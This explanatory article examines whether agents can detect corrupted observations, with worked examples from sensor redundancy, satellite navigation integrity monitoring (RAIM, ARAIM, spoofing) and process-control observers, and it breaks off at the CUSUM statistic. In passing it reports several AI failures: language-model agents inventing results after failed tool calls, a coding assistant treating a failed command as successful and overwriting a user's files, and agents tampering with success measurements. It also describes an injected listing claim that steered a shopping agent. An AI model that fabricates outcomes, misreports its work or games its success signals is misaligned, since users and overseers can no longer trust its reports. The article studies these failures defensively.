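# Can agents detect corruption of their own perceptual inputs before acting on them?

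## What counts as detecting a corrupted observation

An agent is a system that chooses its actions based on what it observes. An autopilot reads airspeed and attitude, a plant controller reads pressures and tank levels, and a software agent built on a language model reads web pages, files and the replies of the programs it calls, known as tools. An observation is anything from which an agent infers the state of the world, including a reward or a message that a task is complete. It is corrupt if it differs from what an intact channel would have delivered, whether a worn part or a hostile person caused the difference. The question is when an agent can notice the corruption before it acts.

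An agent can check an observation only against other observations, its memory of earlier ones, or a model's prediction. The other observations may have the same defect, and the memory and the model both come from earlier observations, often through the same channel. A monitor is a test, inside the agent or beside it, of whether to trust an observation. Strictly speaking, it detects disagreement, which may come from corruption but also from ordinary noise, a poor model or a real change in the world. A corruption that fits everything else the agent has produces no disagreement, so a monitor can't detect it.

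The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists tool outputs, retrieved passages, web content, logs, sensors and messages from other agents as inputs at risk for language-model agents. It also describes a shift from manipulating an agent's prompt to manipulating the evidence the agent gathers.

### Faults, attacks and unfamiliar inputs

The cause of a corruption determines which assumptions a monitor can rely on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates natural faults, such as those caused by physical wear or radiation, from human-made faults, which it divides into malicious and non-malicious. Natural faults are not deliberate. Engineers can estimate how often a type of sensor fails, and if two sensors fail for unrelated reasons, they are very unlikely to go wrong at the same time and by the same amount. Assumptions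 about which corruptions can occur, how often, and how many at once make up a fault model.

Most assumptions about random faults fail when there is an attacker. Nobody can infer the frequency of attacks from the hardware, and an attacker can wait until an error would do the most harm or corrupt two sources so that they match. *MDRC* (2026), a study of traffic-signal controllers, therefore separates random noise from errors that an attacker shapes by querying the controller, and treats readings lost to damage or jamming as a third case.

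An attacker can corrupt an agent's observations without touching a sensor. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes an agent told to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Each listing contains the platform's rating and a tags field that the merchant fills in. A merchant rated 3.9 writes in its tags that the platform rates it 4.9, and the agent orders there instead of from the restaurant with the highest actual rating, 4.5. Counting this as corruption stretches the definition a little, since the tags arrived exactly as the merchant wrote them. The problem is that the merchant made a claim only the platform has the authority to make. A monitor that knows who controls each field can detect this, but it is then checking authority rather than truth, since, as Kariyappa and colleagues point out, the merchant oversteps even if the claim is correct.

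An input can be unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, without being corrupted. For example, a camera can accurately capture a snow-covered road for a model trained only on dry ones. But a failing sensor also produces inputs unlike the training data, and *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) makes use of this overlap. When an input looks corrupt enough to endanger the choice of action, the agent favors its own predictions of how the world will develop. This helps when the sensor is broken, but if the sensor is sound and the world has changed, it leads the agent to discard accurate observations.

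### Three sensors and a threshold

Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and they read 10.1, 9.9 and 14.0. The agent does not know the true value, so it uses the mean, 11.33, as its estimate. The residuals, which are the readings minus this estimate, are −1.23, −1.43 and 2.67. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a residual more generally as a fault indicator based on the deviation between measurements and a model's calculations. Here the model is the assumption that all three sensors measure the same quantity.

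The squared residuals sum to 10.69. If nothing is wrong and the errors are normally distributed, this sum has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom (three readings, less one for the mean computed from them). According to a standard table such as FIU's *The χ2 distribution*, the sum would then exceed 9.21 only 1% of the time. The monitor uses 9.21 as its threshold, so it raises an alarm. *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, by Pullen and Joerger, explains that satellite-navigation receivers also use redundant measurements to check themselves.

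Choosing 1% fixes the false alarm rate, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The rate of missed detections, which are corruptions the monitor fails to flag, still depends on the size of the error. If the third sensor had read 13.7, the sum would have stayed below the threshold and the mean would still have been more than a unit too high. If one sensor has a steady error of 4 units and ordinary noise affects all three readings, the monitor misses the error about 35% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 5.99 cuts the misses to about 16% but causes five times as many false alarms.

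No threshold helps when the same error affects every sensor. Suppose the true value is 10 and healthy sensors would read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, but something adds 4 to each reading. The agent sees 14.1, 13.9 and 14.0. The mean is 14.0 and the squared residuals sum to 0.02, so there is no alarm. The sum would be the same without the corruption, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the residuals unchanged. This is common-mode corruption, which shifts several sources consistently, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. A shared power supply or a shared calibration mistake can cause it without any attacker. Avizienis and colleagues list common-mode failures, where designers had assumed independent ones, among the reasons fault tolerance falls short. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would not help, but adding a different kind of sensor might.

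Detecting a corruption also doesn't require finding its source. IFAC distinguishes detection from isolation, which establishes a fault's kind and location, and from identification, which establishes its size and behaviour over time, though many writers use "identification" for finding the source. In the example, the agent can look for the source by leaving out one sensor at a time. Without the third, the other two agree almost perfectly. Without the first or the second, the remaining pair gives a sum of 8.4 or 7.6, above the 1% threshold for two readings, 6.63. So if at most one sensor can be faulty, the third is at fault. If two could fail in the same way, the true value could equally be 14. With only two sensors, reading 10 and 14, the agent would know that something was wrong but not which sensor to believe.

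Recovery is a separate ability. In this example, the agent can recover by dropping the third reading and continuing with 10.0. It could also recover without detecting anything, by always using the middle reading, 10.1. Avizienis and colleagues call this masking, and warn that it can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. Language-model agents are known to do the opposite, detecting a failure without recovering from it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that after a failed tool call, agents may repeat the call fruitlessly, drift from the goal or assert a result that they never obtained. Studies therefore need to report detection and recovery separately. *MDRC* applies its recovery method directly to attacked observations, so its results measure recovery but don't show whether any monitor would have noticed the attack.

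### Why alarms are hard to act on when corruption is rare

Suppose that corruption affects 1 step in 10,000, and that a monitor detects 95% of corrupted steps with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million steps there are 100 corrupted ones, of which the monitor flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean steps, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or 0.94%. In general, if p is the frequency of corruption, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

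p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When p is very small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson worked this out for a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which bear traces of an intrusion. Even a monitor that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to go by, but judged from research on plant operators that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

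Language-model agents are far from such rates. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

The alarms are still useful. In the example, an alarm raises the probability of corruption from 0.01% to 0.94%, which is hardly enough to justify shutting down a plant but easily enough to justify taking the reading again. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the monitor useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting times. Suppose the agent waits for alarms on two successive steps, the corruption lasts through both, and the monitor's errors on them are independent. The false alarm rate drops to 1 in 10,000, the detection rate drops to about 90%, and nearly half of the alarms are now real. Independence is an optimistic assumption,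 since a badly fitted model tends to repeat its errors. Waiting for a second alarm also takes time, which the agent may not have.

### What "before acting" demands

An alarm must come before the agent takes a step it cannot undo. For cars, the standard ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within it (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). Engineers can record when a fault began, but Jones and colleagues note that current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. Satellite navigation has a similar limit, the time to alert. Under the definitions in Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an event can still count as an integrity failure if the alarm comes after that limit.

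For a software agent, the order of steps matters more than the time elapsed. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in the tools of agents doing retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. The study compared the step at which contrary evidence reached the agent with the step at which the agent first used the disputed fact. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence arrived before first use in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. Only the 17 show an agent going wrong when it already had the evidence. In the other 27, the agent could have found the evidence in time but did not look, since the study included only cases in which some permitted sequence of steps would have exposed it early enough.

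The first use of a corrupted observation is sometimes reversible, as when an agent can still correct a message to a customer, but not always. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page records a user's report from July 2025 that Google's coding assistant treated a failed command to create a directory as if it had worked, then moved files in a way that overwrote all but one. A report in the database attributes this to the lack of a read-back to confirm that the directory existed. That check would have taken almost no effort, but it could not have saved the files once they had all been moved.

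The agent must also have something safer to do. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying on some estimate of its speed. Handing the decision to a person is a common fallback, but attackers can exploit it. *ConfGuard* (2026), which concerns agents that schedule machine maintenance, counts forced abstention as an attacker's second goal. An attacker who cannot change the decision may still set off enough alarms to stop the agent from doing useful work. The paper also requires that the monitor be out of the attacker's reach, since otherwise it offers no protection.

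### When the corrupted observation is the report of success

A success signal is an observation from which an agent or its overseer concludes that the task was done, such as a passed test, a reward or a tool's confirmation. It is a special case because it would normally reveal other errors. A delivery robot with a faulty map finds out that something is wrong when it fails to arrive. If its arrival signal is also corrupt, the fault in the map stays hidden and the robot has no reason to look for it.

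Many success signals are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they show only that a command was sent, not that it worked. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a relief valve. The operators thought the valve was shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

A separate reward channel would help, but agents often lack one. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) assume that a deployed agent works out its reward from its own history of actions and observations, so whoever controls the observations can also manipulate the reward. They add that rewards are often sparse or late, and may expose an attack only when catastrophic damage is inevitable. Taking several measurements of success fails in the same way as the three sensors if one cause can shift all the measurements.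 Researchers call it measurement tampering when that cause is the agent itself, which can happen if its training favours the measurements over the outcome.

### Kinds of evidence

A guarantee calculated from a fault model can bound the probability of failures too rare to observe in a test, but it holds only if the model is correct. Trials with simulated faults can check the equipment. Blanch (2026) describes a procedure for navigation receivers that draws a fault at random, simulates an hour of signals, and counts a failure if the position error ever exceeds the calculated bound without being detected. Because the faults come from the assumed set, passing the test does not show that the set includes every possible fault.

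An impossibility proof applies to every monitor that uses the same observations, because no test can do better than guessing when a corruption leaves the statistics of those observations unchanged. The proof does not show how often anyone could produce such a corruption.

Experiments with random faults measure detection rates, but only for the faults the experimenters chose. A monitor that does well against noise may do badly against an adaptive attacker, who knows or can query the monitor and chooses the corruption accordingly. One successful attack in a trial establishes a weakness, but repeated failures may only reflect the attackers' limited budget or imagination. Accidents and deployed systems provide evidence from real conditions, but investigators mostly study the corruptions that did harm, and the records seldom show how many a monitor caught in time or how many nobody noticed.

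## Guarantees calculated in advance: satellite navigation

An aircraft's satellite receiver can calculate, before an approach begins, how wrong its position could be without setting off an alarm. In this method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the receiver picks up more satellites than it needs, tests whether their signals agree, and calculates how large an error that test could miss with the satellites currently in view. RAIM has supported aircraft navigation since 1993, according to the joint European and American WG-C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015). Berz (2026), in *Advanced RAIM*, calls it essential to most air transport operations today.

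### From signals to a residual

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and the data needed to work out its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Engineers call these distances pseudoranges because the receiver's clock is cheap, and a clock error of one microsecond changes every distance by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore has to solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock offset (Borre, 2009, *GPS Easy Suite II*).

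Distance is not a linear function of position, so the receiver starts from a rough position and solves for small corrections to it. With n satellites in view, the model is

y = Gx + ε + f

Here y lists the differences between the measured pseudoranges and those expected at the rough position, and x holds the corrections to the three coordinates and the clock. Each row of G contains the direction of one satellite and a 1 for the clock. The noise is ε, and f is the fault, which is zero for every healthy satellite. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ on all the signals, the least-squares fix is

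x̂ = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀy

The estimate x̂ is the position and clock offset that minimize the sum of the squared misfits. The misfits that remain, r = y − Gx̂, are the residual. The receiver divides the sum of their squares by σ² and applies the chi-square test from the three-sensor example, now with n − 4 degrees of freedom because the fix estimates four unknowns.

With four satellites, a receiver can calculate its position but cannot check it, because four unknowns can fit four measurements exactly, whether or not any are faulty. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect a fault but not identify the faulty satellite, since leaving out any one of the five gives four measurements that again fit exactly. With six, the receiver can find the faulty satellite by leaving out one at a time, as with the three sensors, and continue without it. Using a second constellation, such as Europe's Galileo beside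 the American GPS, adds another clock offset to solve for, so the receiver needs one more satellite.

These counts assume that the satellites are well spread across the sky. *RAIM and Failure Mode Slope* (Uwineza and Farrell, 2023) gives an example with five satellites, two of them in the same direction. Those two can be checked against each other, but a fault in any of the other three goes entirely into the position fix and leaves no residual.

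### How large an error can go unnoticed

The size of the residual does not reliably indicate the size of the position error. Another of Uwineza and Farrell's examples has six satellites and a σ of 3.3 metres. Leaving noise aside, an error of 100 metres in the first satellite's pseudorange moves the horizontal fix by 59 metres and produces a residual (the square root of the summed squares) of only 28 metres. The same error in the sixth satellite's pseudorange moves the fix by 21 metres and produces a residual of 76 metres. The slope, which is the ratio of position error to residual, is 2.14 for the first satellite and 0.28 for the sixth. It depends on where the satellites are and which one is faulty, but not on the size of the fault. An error in the fourth satellite's pseudorange moves the fix furthest, by 73 metres, but it also leaves a residual of 59 metres, so the fourth satellite's slope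 is lower than the first's.

The steepest slope determines how much position error the test can miss. Suppose the designer accepts a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and wants the receiver to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous faults. With six satellites there are two degrees of freedom, which puts the threshold at a residual of 4.8σ, or 15.8 metres. Noise can cancel part of a fault's effect, so a fault must contribute about 7.8σ, or 25.8 metres, to the residual before the receiver detects it 999 times in 1,000. Multiplying that by the steepest slope, 2.14, gives a horizontal protection level of 55 metres. This is the bound that the position error should exceed undetected only with a stated small probability. The simple product can be too small because it leaves out the noise in the position fix itself, which later formulas include.

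Three further terms define the safety requirement. The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the error passing that limit and the warning. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes within the time to alert. Because faults are rare, integrity risk can be very low even if the monitor misses some of them. If a satellite fault has a probability of 1 in 10,000 during an approach and the receiver misses 1 dangerous fault in 1,000, the integrity risk from that fault is 1 in 10 million.

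The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is higher, it declares the service unavailable. In the example, the protection level of 55 metres is too high for an approach with a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres, but well within the 185 metres that a less demanding procedure allows. The receiver would declare the service unavailable for the approach even if all six satellites were healthy and the residual were zero, because with the satellites in these positions it could not reliably detect a fault that pushed the position error past the limit.

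The protection level depends on the satellites' positions and the assumed noise, not on the measured values, so an airline can often predict an outage before departure. More satellites usually help, because for a fixed number of faults the worst slope falls as measurements are added.

Borre's classification of outcomes also depends on position error. An alarm counts as false if the position error is within the limit, even when a satellite is faulty. By that standard, many alarms caused by the sixth satellite would count as false, although the corruption was real. This is reasonable for a pilot, but it makes such false alarm rates hard to compare with those of monitors designed to detect corruption itself.

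### What an approach with vertical guidance requires

The most demanding use planned for this kind of monitoring is guiding an aircraft down towards a runway. An aircraft using LPV-200 (localizer performance with vertical guidance) can descend to 200 feet above touchdown before the pilot must be able to see enough to land, and the limit for LPV-250 is 250 feet. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the requirements for LPV-200 in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. *WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) translates them into targets for a receiver, and the subgroup's 2015 report gives the time to alert.

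| | LPV-200 | LPV-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m | 50 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 40 m |
| Time to alert | 6 s | 6 s |
| Integrity risk per approach | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* gives the LPV-200 requirement as 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, so the reference algorithm's budget is stricter. Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence by observation would take about 30 million approaches without a failure.

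An airliner descending at three degrees and 70 metres per second loses about 22 metres of height in six seconds. A warning from the ground cannot be relied on to reach the pilot that quickly. In the design the subgroup calls offline, the constellation operators remove faulty satellites within hours, and the aircraft has to protect itself until then.

Staying within the alert limit is not enough for a good landing, so ICAO's criteria for LPV-200 also require a vertical error below 4 metres 95% of the time, and below 10 metres in all but 1 in 10 million cases when there is no fault. Faults too small to be detected with certainty must not cause vertical errors above 15 metres more than 0.001% of the time.

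An alarm during an approach is also disruptive, since the crew may have to abandon the landing. ICAO limits all losses of service to 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds. Blanch, Walter and colleagues' *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* allots half of this, 4 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, to false alarms. Suppose there are 20 satellites in view and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault during the approach. Then a fault occurs about once in 5,000 approaches. Even if only one fault in ten were large enough to set off the alarm, five alarms in six would be real. The true share is probably lower, since the assumed fault rates are deliberately pessimistic. False alarms far outnumbered real ones for the intrusion monitors that Axelsson considered, but here the designers can keep false alarms well below the rate of faults because they know the noise well.

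### Advanced RAIM: one fix for every fault hypothesis

The original RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time, which is reasonable with a handful of satellites but much less so with thirty. In Uwineza and Farrell's six-satellite example, allowing for two faults raises the steepest slope from 2.14 to 6.8, which would raise the protection level from 55 metres to about 175. The worst pair is the first and sixth satellites, although the sixth was the least harmful on its own. With three faults the slope is infinite, so the faults can shift the position fix without producing any residual.

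Advanced RAIM extends the method to several constellations and two signal frequencies, and its reference algorithm uses solution separation to handle simultaneous faults. In *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM*, Joerger (2016) describes solution separation and the chi-square test on residuals as the two most widely implemented approaches.

The receiver first lists fault hypotheses, such as "satellite 3 is faulty" or "all of Galileo is faulty". For each hypothesis k, it computes a position fix from only the satellites that would not be faulty under k, and compares it with the fix from all the satellites. If the two differ by more than a threshold Tₖ, it raises an alarm. The receiver sets the thresholds by dividing the permitted false alarm probability among the comparisons.

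Suppose that satellite 3 really is faulty. The fix without it contains only ordinary noise. If the full fix lies within Tₖ of that fix, then the full fix can be wrong by at most Tₖ plus the ordinary noise. This holds however large the fault is, so nobody has to guess its size. For the vertical direction, the receiver then finds the protection level VPL that solves

2Q(VPL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = risk budget

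Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The first term is the risk when no satellite is faulty, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full fix. Each term in the sum is the risk under one fault hypothesis. In that term, pₖ is the probability of the fault before any measurement, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the fix that avoids that fault. The full version also allows for small constant biases in the signals.

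For example, one term might cover a hypothesis with a prior probability of 10⁻⁴, a threshold of 12 metres and a σₖ of 3 metres, and be given a tenth of a 10⁻⁷ budget. Q must then equal 10⁻⁴, which happens at 3.72 standard deviations, so the protection level has to be at least 12 + 11.2 = 23.2 metres. With a prior of 10⁻⁵, 21.3 metres would be enough, so a tenfold change in the prior moves the protection level by less than 2 metres. But if the designer assumes 10⁻⁵ and the true prior is 10⁻⁴, the bound on the risk from this fault is ten times too low, and the receiver's output would not show the error.

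The priors also determine which fault hypotheses need their own position fix. Blanch and colleagues consider 20 satellites, each with a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The 190 possible pairs of simultaneous faults have a total probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, nineteen times the whole risk budget, so the receiver has to monitor every pair. Three or more simultaneous faults have a probability of at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁹, which the designers subtract from the budget instead of having the receiver monitor those cases. If each satellite's fault probability were 10⁻⁵, the total for pairs would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, and the receiver could leave them unmonitored too.

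Some fault hypotheses leave too few satellites to compute a position. The receiver cannot test these, so it must subtract their full probability from the budget. For example, a receiver that uses only GPS has no usable satellites if all of GPS is faulty. If the probability of that fault is 10⁻⁴, it is a thousand times the budget, and no protection level is large enough to meet the requirement.

When a comparison fails, the receiver can search for a smaller set of satellites that passes every test and use that instead. Each additional set it may try adds a chance of accepting a bad one, so the risk budget has to cover all of them. Blanch and colleagues also keep a chi-square test to check the fault model. If the residuals are too large but every pair of fixes agrees, the cause is probably not on the list of hypotheses. The receiver must then treat its protection level as invalid and may not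 exclude satellites to repair the fix.

Solution separation gives the lowest integrity risk of any test with the same false alarm rate when there is a single possible fault and a least-squares fix, according to *Advanced RAIM*. With many hypotheses, the best test is much harder to find, and the formula above gives only an upper limit on the risk.

### Where the fault probabilities come from

Because the receiver cannot estimate the fault probabilities from its own measurements during a flight, it gets them from an integrity support message that a ground organisation prepares. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (2019) lists the message's four safety-critical parameters: the probability of a satellite fault, the probability of a constellation fault, and limits on the random and the constant errors of a healthy signal. The limit on random errors is a normal distribution chosen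 to be wider than the actual error distribution. If real errors have heavier tails than that normal distribution, the calculated risk is too low.

The evidence for these values comes from years of monitoring. The US Federal Aviation Administration's reports, such as *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* (2023), cover GPS from 2008 and Galileo from 2020. But *Advanced RAIM* says that past service could not establish such low probabilities even if fault rates never changed. The operators therefore have to publish commitments on how often faults will begin and how quickly they will remove them. Someone must then judge whether those commitments can be trusted, and according to the chapter, an operator is unlikely to accept liability for breaking one.

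Relying on commitments can also make the service less available than the satellites' actual performance would allow. In 2015 the smallest range error guaranteed in GPS broadcasts was 2.4 metres. The WG-C ARAIM Technical Subgroup calculated that even 2.0 metres would be too large for LPV-200. Actual errors were about one metre or less, which would have been small enough.

Constellation faults are harder to assess than single ones. One satellite's clock can drift without affecting the others, but all the satellites in a constellation share a ground segment. *Advanced RAIM* lists corrupted Earth orientation data as a likely cause of such faults. If the operator uploads the wrong value for the Earth's orientation, every satellite reports a position rotated by the same angle, and the fix rotates with them, so the signals are wrong but still agree with one another. The chapter counts two observed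 constellation-wide faults in Russia's GLONASS, and the subgroup's report mentions a failure in April 2014 that affected most GLONASS satellites.

Advanced RAIM can detect such a fault by comparing the fix from one constellation with the fix from another. Older receivers that rely on GPS alone have to assume that the fault almost never happens. For its single-constellation calculations, the subgroup used a fault probability of 10⁻⁸, which it described as comparable to existing RAIM but lower than GPS's own performance commitment. Part of the existing guarantee has therefore rested on a lower fault probability than the operator was prepared to promise.

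### Status in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 ICAO announced that its Council had adopted standards for Advanced RAIM, as Amendment 94 to Annex 10, Volume I. In September 2026 Berz, the rapporteur of ICAO's working group on these standards, estimated that the first horizontal service would begin in about 2026 and vertical guidance in about 2030. The industry was still developing its receiver standards, and GPS and Galileo broadcasts of integrity support messages were also still in development. The first version is to use default values based on the operators' commitments, with broadcast updates to follow.

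The long-established guarantee covers only horizontal position. LPV-200 approaches already exist, but they have relied on satellite-based augmentation systems, in which ground stations monitor the satellites and send corrections and warnings to the aircraft. The figures for worldwide vertical guidance by Advanced RAIM are still design targets. The horizontal service will let engineers collect data on vertical performance before anyone depends on vertical guidance.

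### Independent faults and a forger of every signal

RAIM and Advanced RAIM guarantee that the probability of a dangerous position error without a timely warning stays below a stated limit, provided that the fault model is correct. They do not guarantee that every fault will be detected or that the service will stay available. For the model to be correct, healthy signals must stay within the assumed noise, faults must be no more frequent than the assumed prior probabilities, and faults treated as independent must be independent.

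Satellite hardware meets these conditions fairly well, since clocks on different satellites fail for unrelated reasons. An unplanned fault is also unlikely to have exactly the size and direction that would hide it.

Spoofing violates the model's assumption of independent faults because one cause affects every measurement. A single transmitter can imitate all the satellites in view and give each counterfeit signal the delay it would have at some false position. This common-mode corruption leaves the residual as small as it would be at the true position. Excluding satellites does not help, because every smaller set gives the same false position, and neither does adding a second constellation if the transmitter imitates that too. If 20 satellites each had an independent fault probability of 10⁻⁴, the probability that all of them were wrong at once would be 10⁻⁸⁰, but airliners now encounter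 such spoofing in flight.

Correcting the prior would not fix the calculation, because years of monitoring the satellites can't show how often someone will attack a flight. *Advanced RAIM* notes that aviation neglects faults that span several constellations because they are sufficiently unlikely, but that judgement is about accidents. If a designer added the hypothesis "every signal is false", no satellites would be left for a separate fix, so the hypothesis's whole probability would count against the risk budget. The receiver would then have to declare itself unavailable unless attacks were rarer than about 1 in 10 million approaches.

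The protection level gives no warning either. It depends on the satellites' apparent positions and the assumed noise, so a receiver locked on to a full set of forged signals can report a small protection level while its position is wrong by kilometres. But if a forger alters only one or two signals, RAIM can detect the resulting disagreement.

Detecting a complete forgery requires information that the forger does not control, such as an inertial sensor's record of the aircraft's motion or a cryptographic signature in the signal. Galileo already authenticates its navigation message, but receivers calculate distance from the signal's timing, which message authentication does not verify. *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, published by the EU's space agency, EUSPA, explains that a newer service is meant to authenticate the ranging signal itself. In September 2026, EUSPA announced the first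 civil position fix to use both kinds of authentication, in a test that included spoofing trials in Norway.

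## Monitors in process control and how long they take to raise an alarm

A satellite receiver can compare spare measurements, but a reactor or a water tank often has only one sensor for each quantity, so process engineers check each sensor against a model of the plant. The model uses earlier readings and the commands sent to pumps and valves to predict the next reading, and the monitor tests how far the actual reading is from the prediction. Because most plants change slowly, the monitor can also add up evidence over many readings to find errors too small to notice in any one of them, but this takes time.

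### Predicting the next reading

Suppose a tank with a base of 2 square metres receives one litre a second more than it loses. Its level should rise by 30 millimetres a minute. If the gauge shows a rise of only 10 millimetres, the gauge may be faulty, but the tank may also be leaking or a valve may not have opened.

For a whole plant, engineers often use a linear model. The state of the plant at step k, such as its levels and temperatures, is x(k), and the model gives the state one step later:

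x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

Here u(k) is the set of commands and w(k) is noise. The set of sensor readings, y(k), depends on the state and on the sensors' own noise, v(k):

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k)

Since the state is not directly visible, a program called an observer keeps an estimate x̂ and corrects it with each reading:

r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Kr(k)

The residual here is the innovation r(k), which is the new reading minus the prediction. The gain K determines how strongly each innovation corrects the estimate. A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain minimizes the mean squared error for the given noise. If the model is right, the noise is normal and nothing has gone wrong, the innovations of a settled Kalman filter are independent and normally distributed around zero (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017, *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*). The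 monitor can therefore apply the same chi-square test as a satellite receiver, with one degree of freedom per sensor. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar observer and sets the alarm threshold to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit.

An observer that uses sensor readings to correct its estimate also brings the sensors' errors into that estimate. In the tank example, suppose the gain is 0.2 and the gauge suddenly starts to read 10 centimetres too high. The innovation is 10 centimetres at first, then 8, then 6.4. Ten readings after the first, it is about 1, and the estimate has moved almost all the way to the false level. The model predicts only changes in level, so with a single gauge the monitor has to detect the jump when it happens or soon afterwards.

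To locate a faulty sensor, engineers can run a bank of observers, each of which ignores a different sensor. A faulty sensor upsets every observer except the one that ignores it. Satellite receivers use the same leave-one-out method, which works only if the remaining sensors and the model are enough to determine the state. Engineers can instead give each observer a single sensor, which makes it possible to locate several simultaneous faults, but few plants have sensors that each reveal the whole state. A leak or a stuck valve makes the shared model wrong, so it usually upsets all the observers, which helps engineers distinguish a change in the plant from a corrupted reading.

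### Learning the normal pattern from records

Many plants have no good model based on physical equations. Engineers can instead use principal-component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in records of normal operation. The monitor scales each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and splits each new set of readings z into a part that these combinations can reproduce and a remainder. It then calculates two statistics:

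T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ

Q = ‖z − ẑ‖²

Here tᵢ is the value of the i-th combination, λᵢ is its normal variance, and ẑ is the part of z that the retained combinations reproduce. T² measures how extreme the readings are along the usual patterns. Q, also called the squared prediction error, measures how far they depart from those patterns.

Suppose a temperature and a pressure normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, and the monitor retains one combination, their shared movement. If both are 3 standard deviations high, T² is 9.5, above its 1% limit of 6.6, and Q is zero. The relation between them is intact, so the plant's operating conditions have probably changed. If the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations high and the pressure 1.5 low, neither reading is unusual on its own and T² is zero, but Q is 4.5 against a limit of about 0.7. A single corrupted sensor usually breaks relations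 like this one, so Q is often more useful for finding it.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a monitor of this kind for a simulated reactor and distillation column. They fitted it to 3,040 samples of 34 measurements and eight controller outputs, covering about 25 hours of normal operation. The controller outputs matter because feedback can hide a sensor fault. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar, so the controller closes the hydrogen vent to raise the reading. If nothing intervened, the reading would return to 3.0 bar while the true pressure rose to 4.2 bar. The reading would then look normal, but the vent would be less open than it usually is at that reading.

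The most common test for such monitors is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a real chemical plant. The standard data, described in *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025), include 52 variables sampled every three minutes and 21 faults, each of which begins eight hours into its test run. At that sampling rate, a false alarm rate of 1% means about five false alarms a day. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the usual detection rate as the percentage of faulty samples that the monitor flags, which does not give the time to the first alarm.

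Some of these faults have long been hard for monitors to detect. According to *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), the literature regards faults 3 and 9 as "undetectable". In that study's own test, which put a fault in only one of ten simulated plants to make detection harder, PCA missed every fault. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) found that after fault 11 began, the statistics of several older methods were below their alarm limits at many points. But these results provide little evidence about detecting corrupted observations, because most of the faults listed in the same paper are real changes in the plant, such as altered process conditions, drifting reaction rates and sticking valves, which intact sensors would report correctly.

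### Adding up small deviations

A monitor that tests each reading separately forgets the last one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

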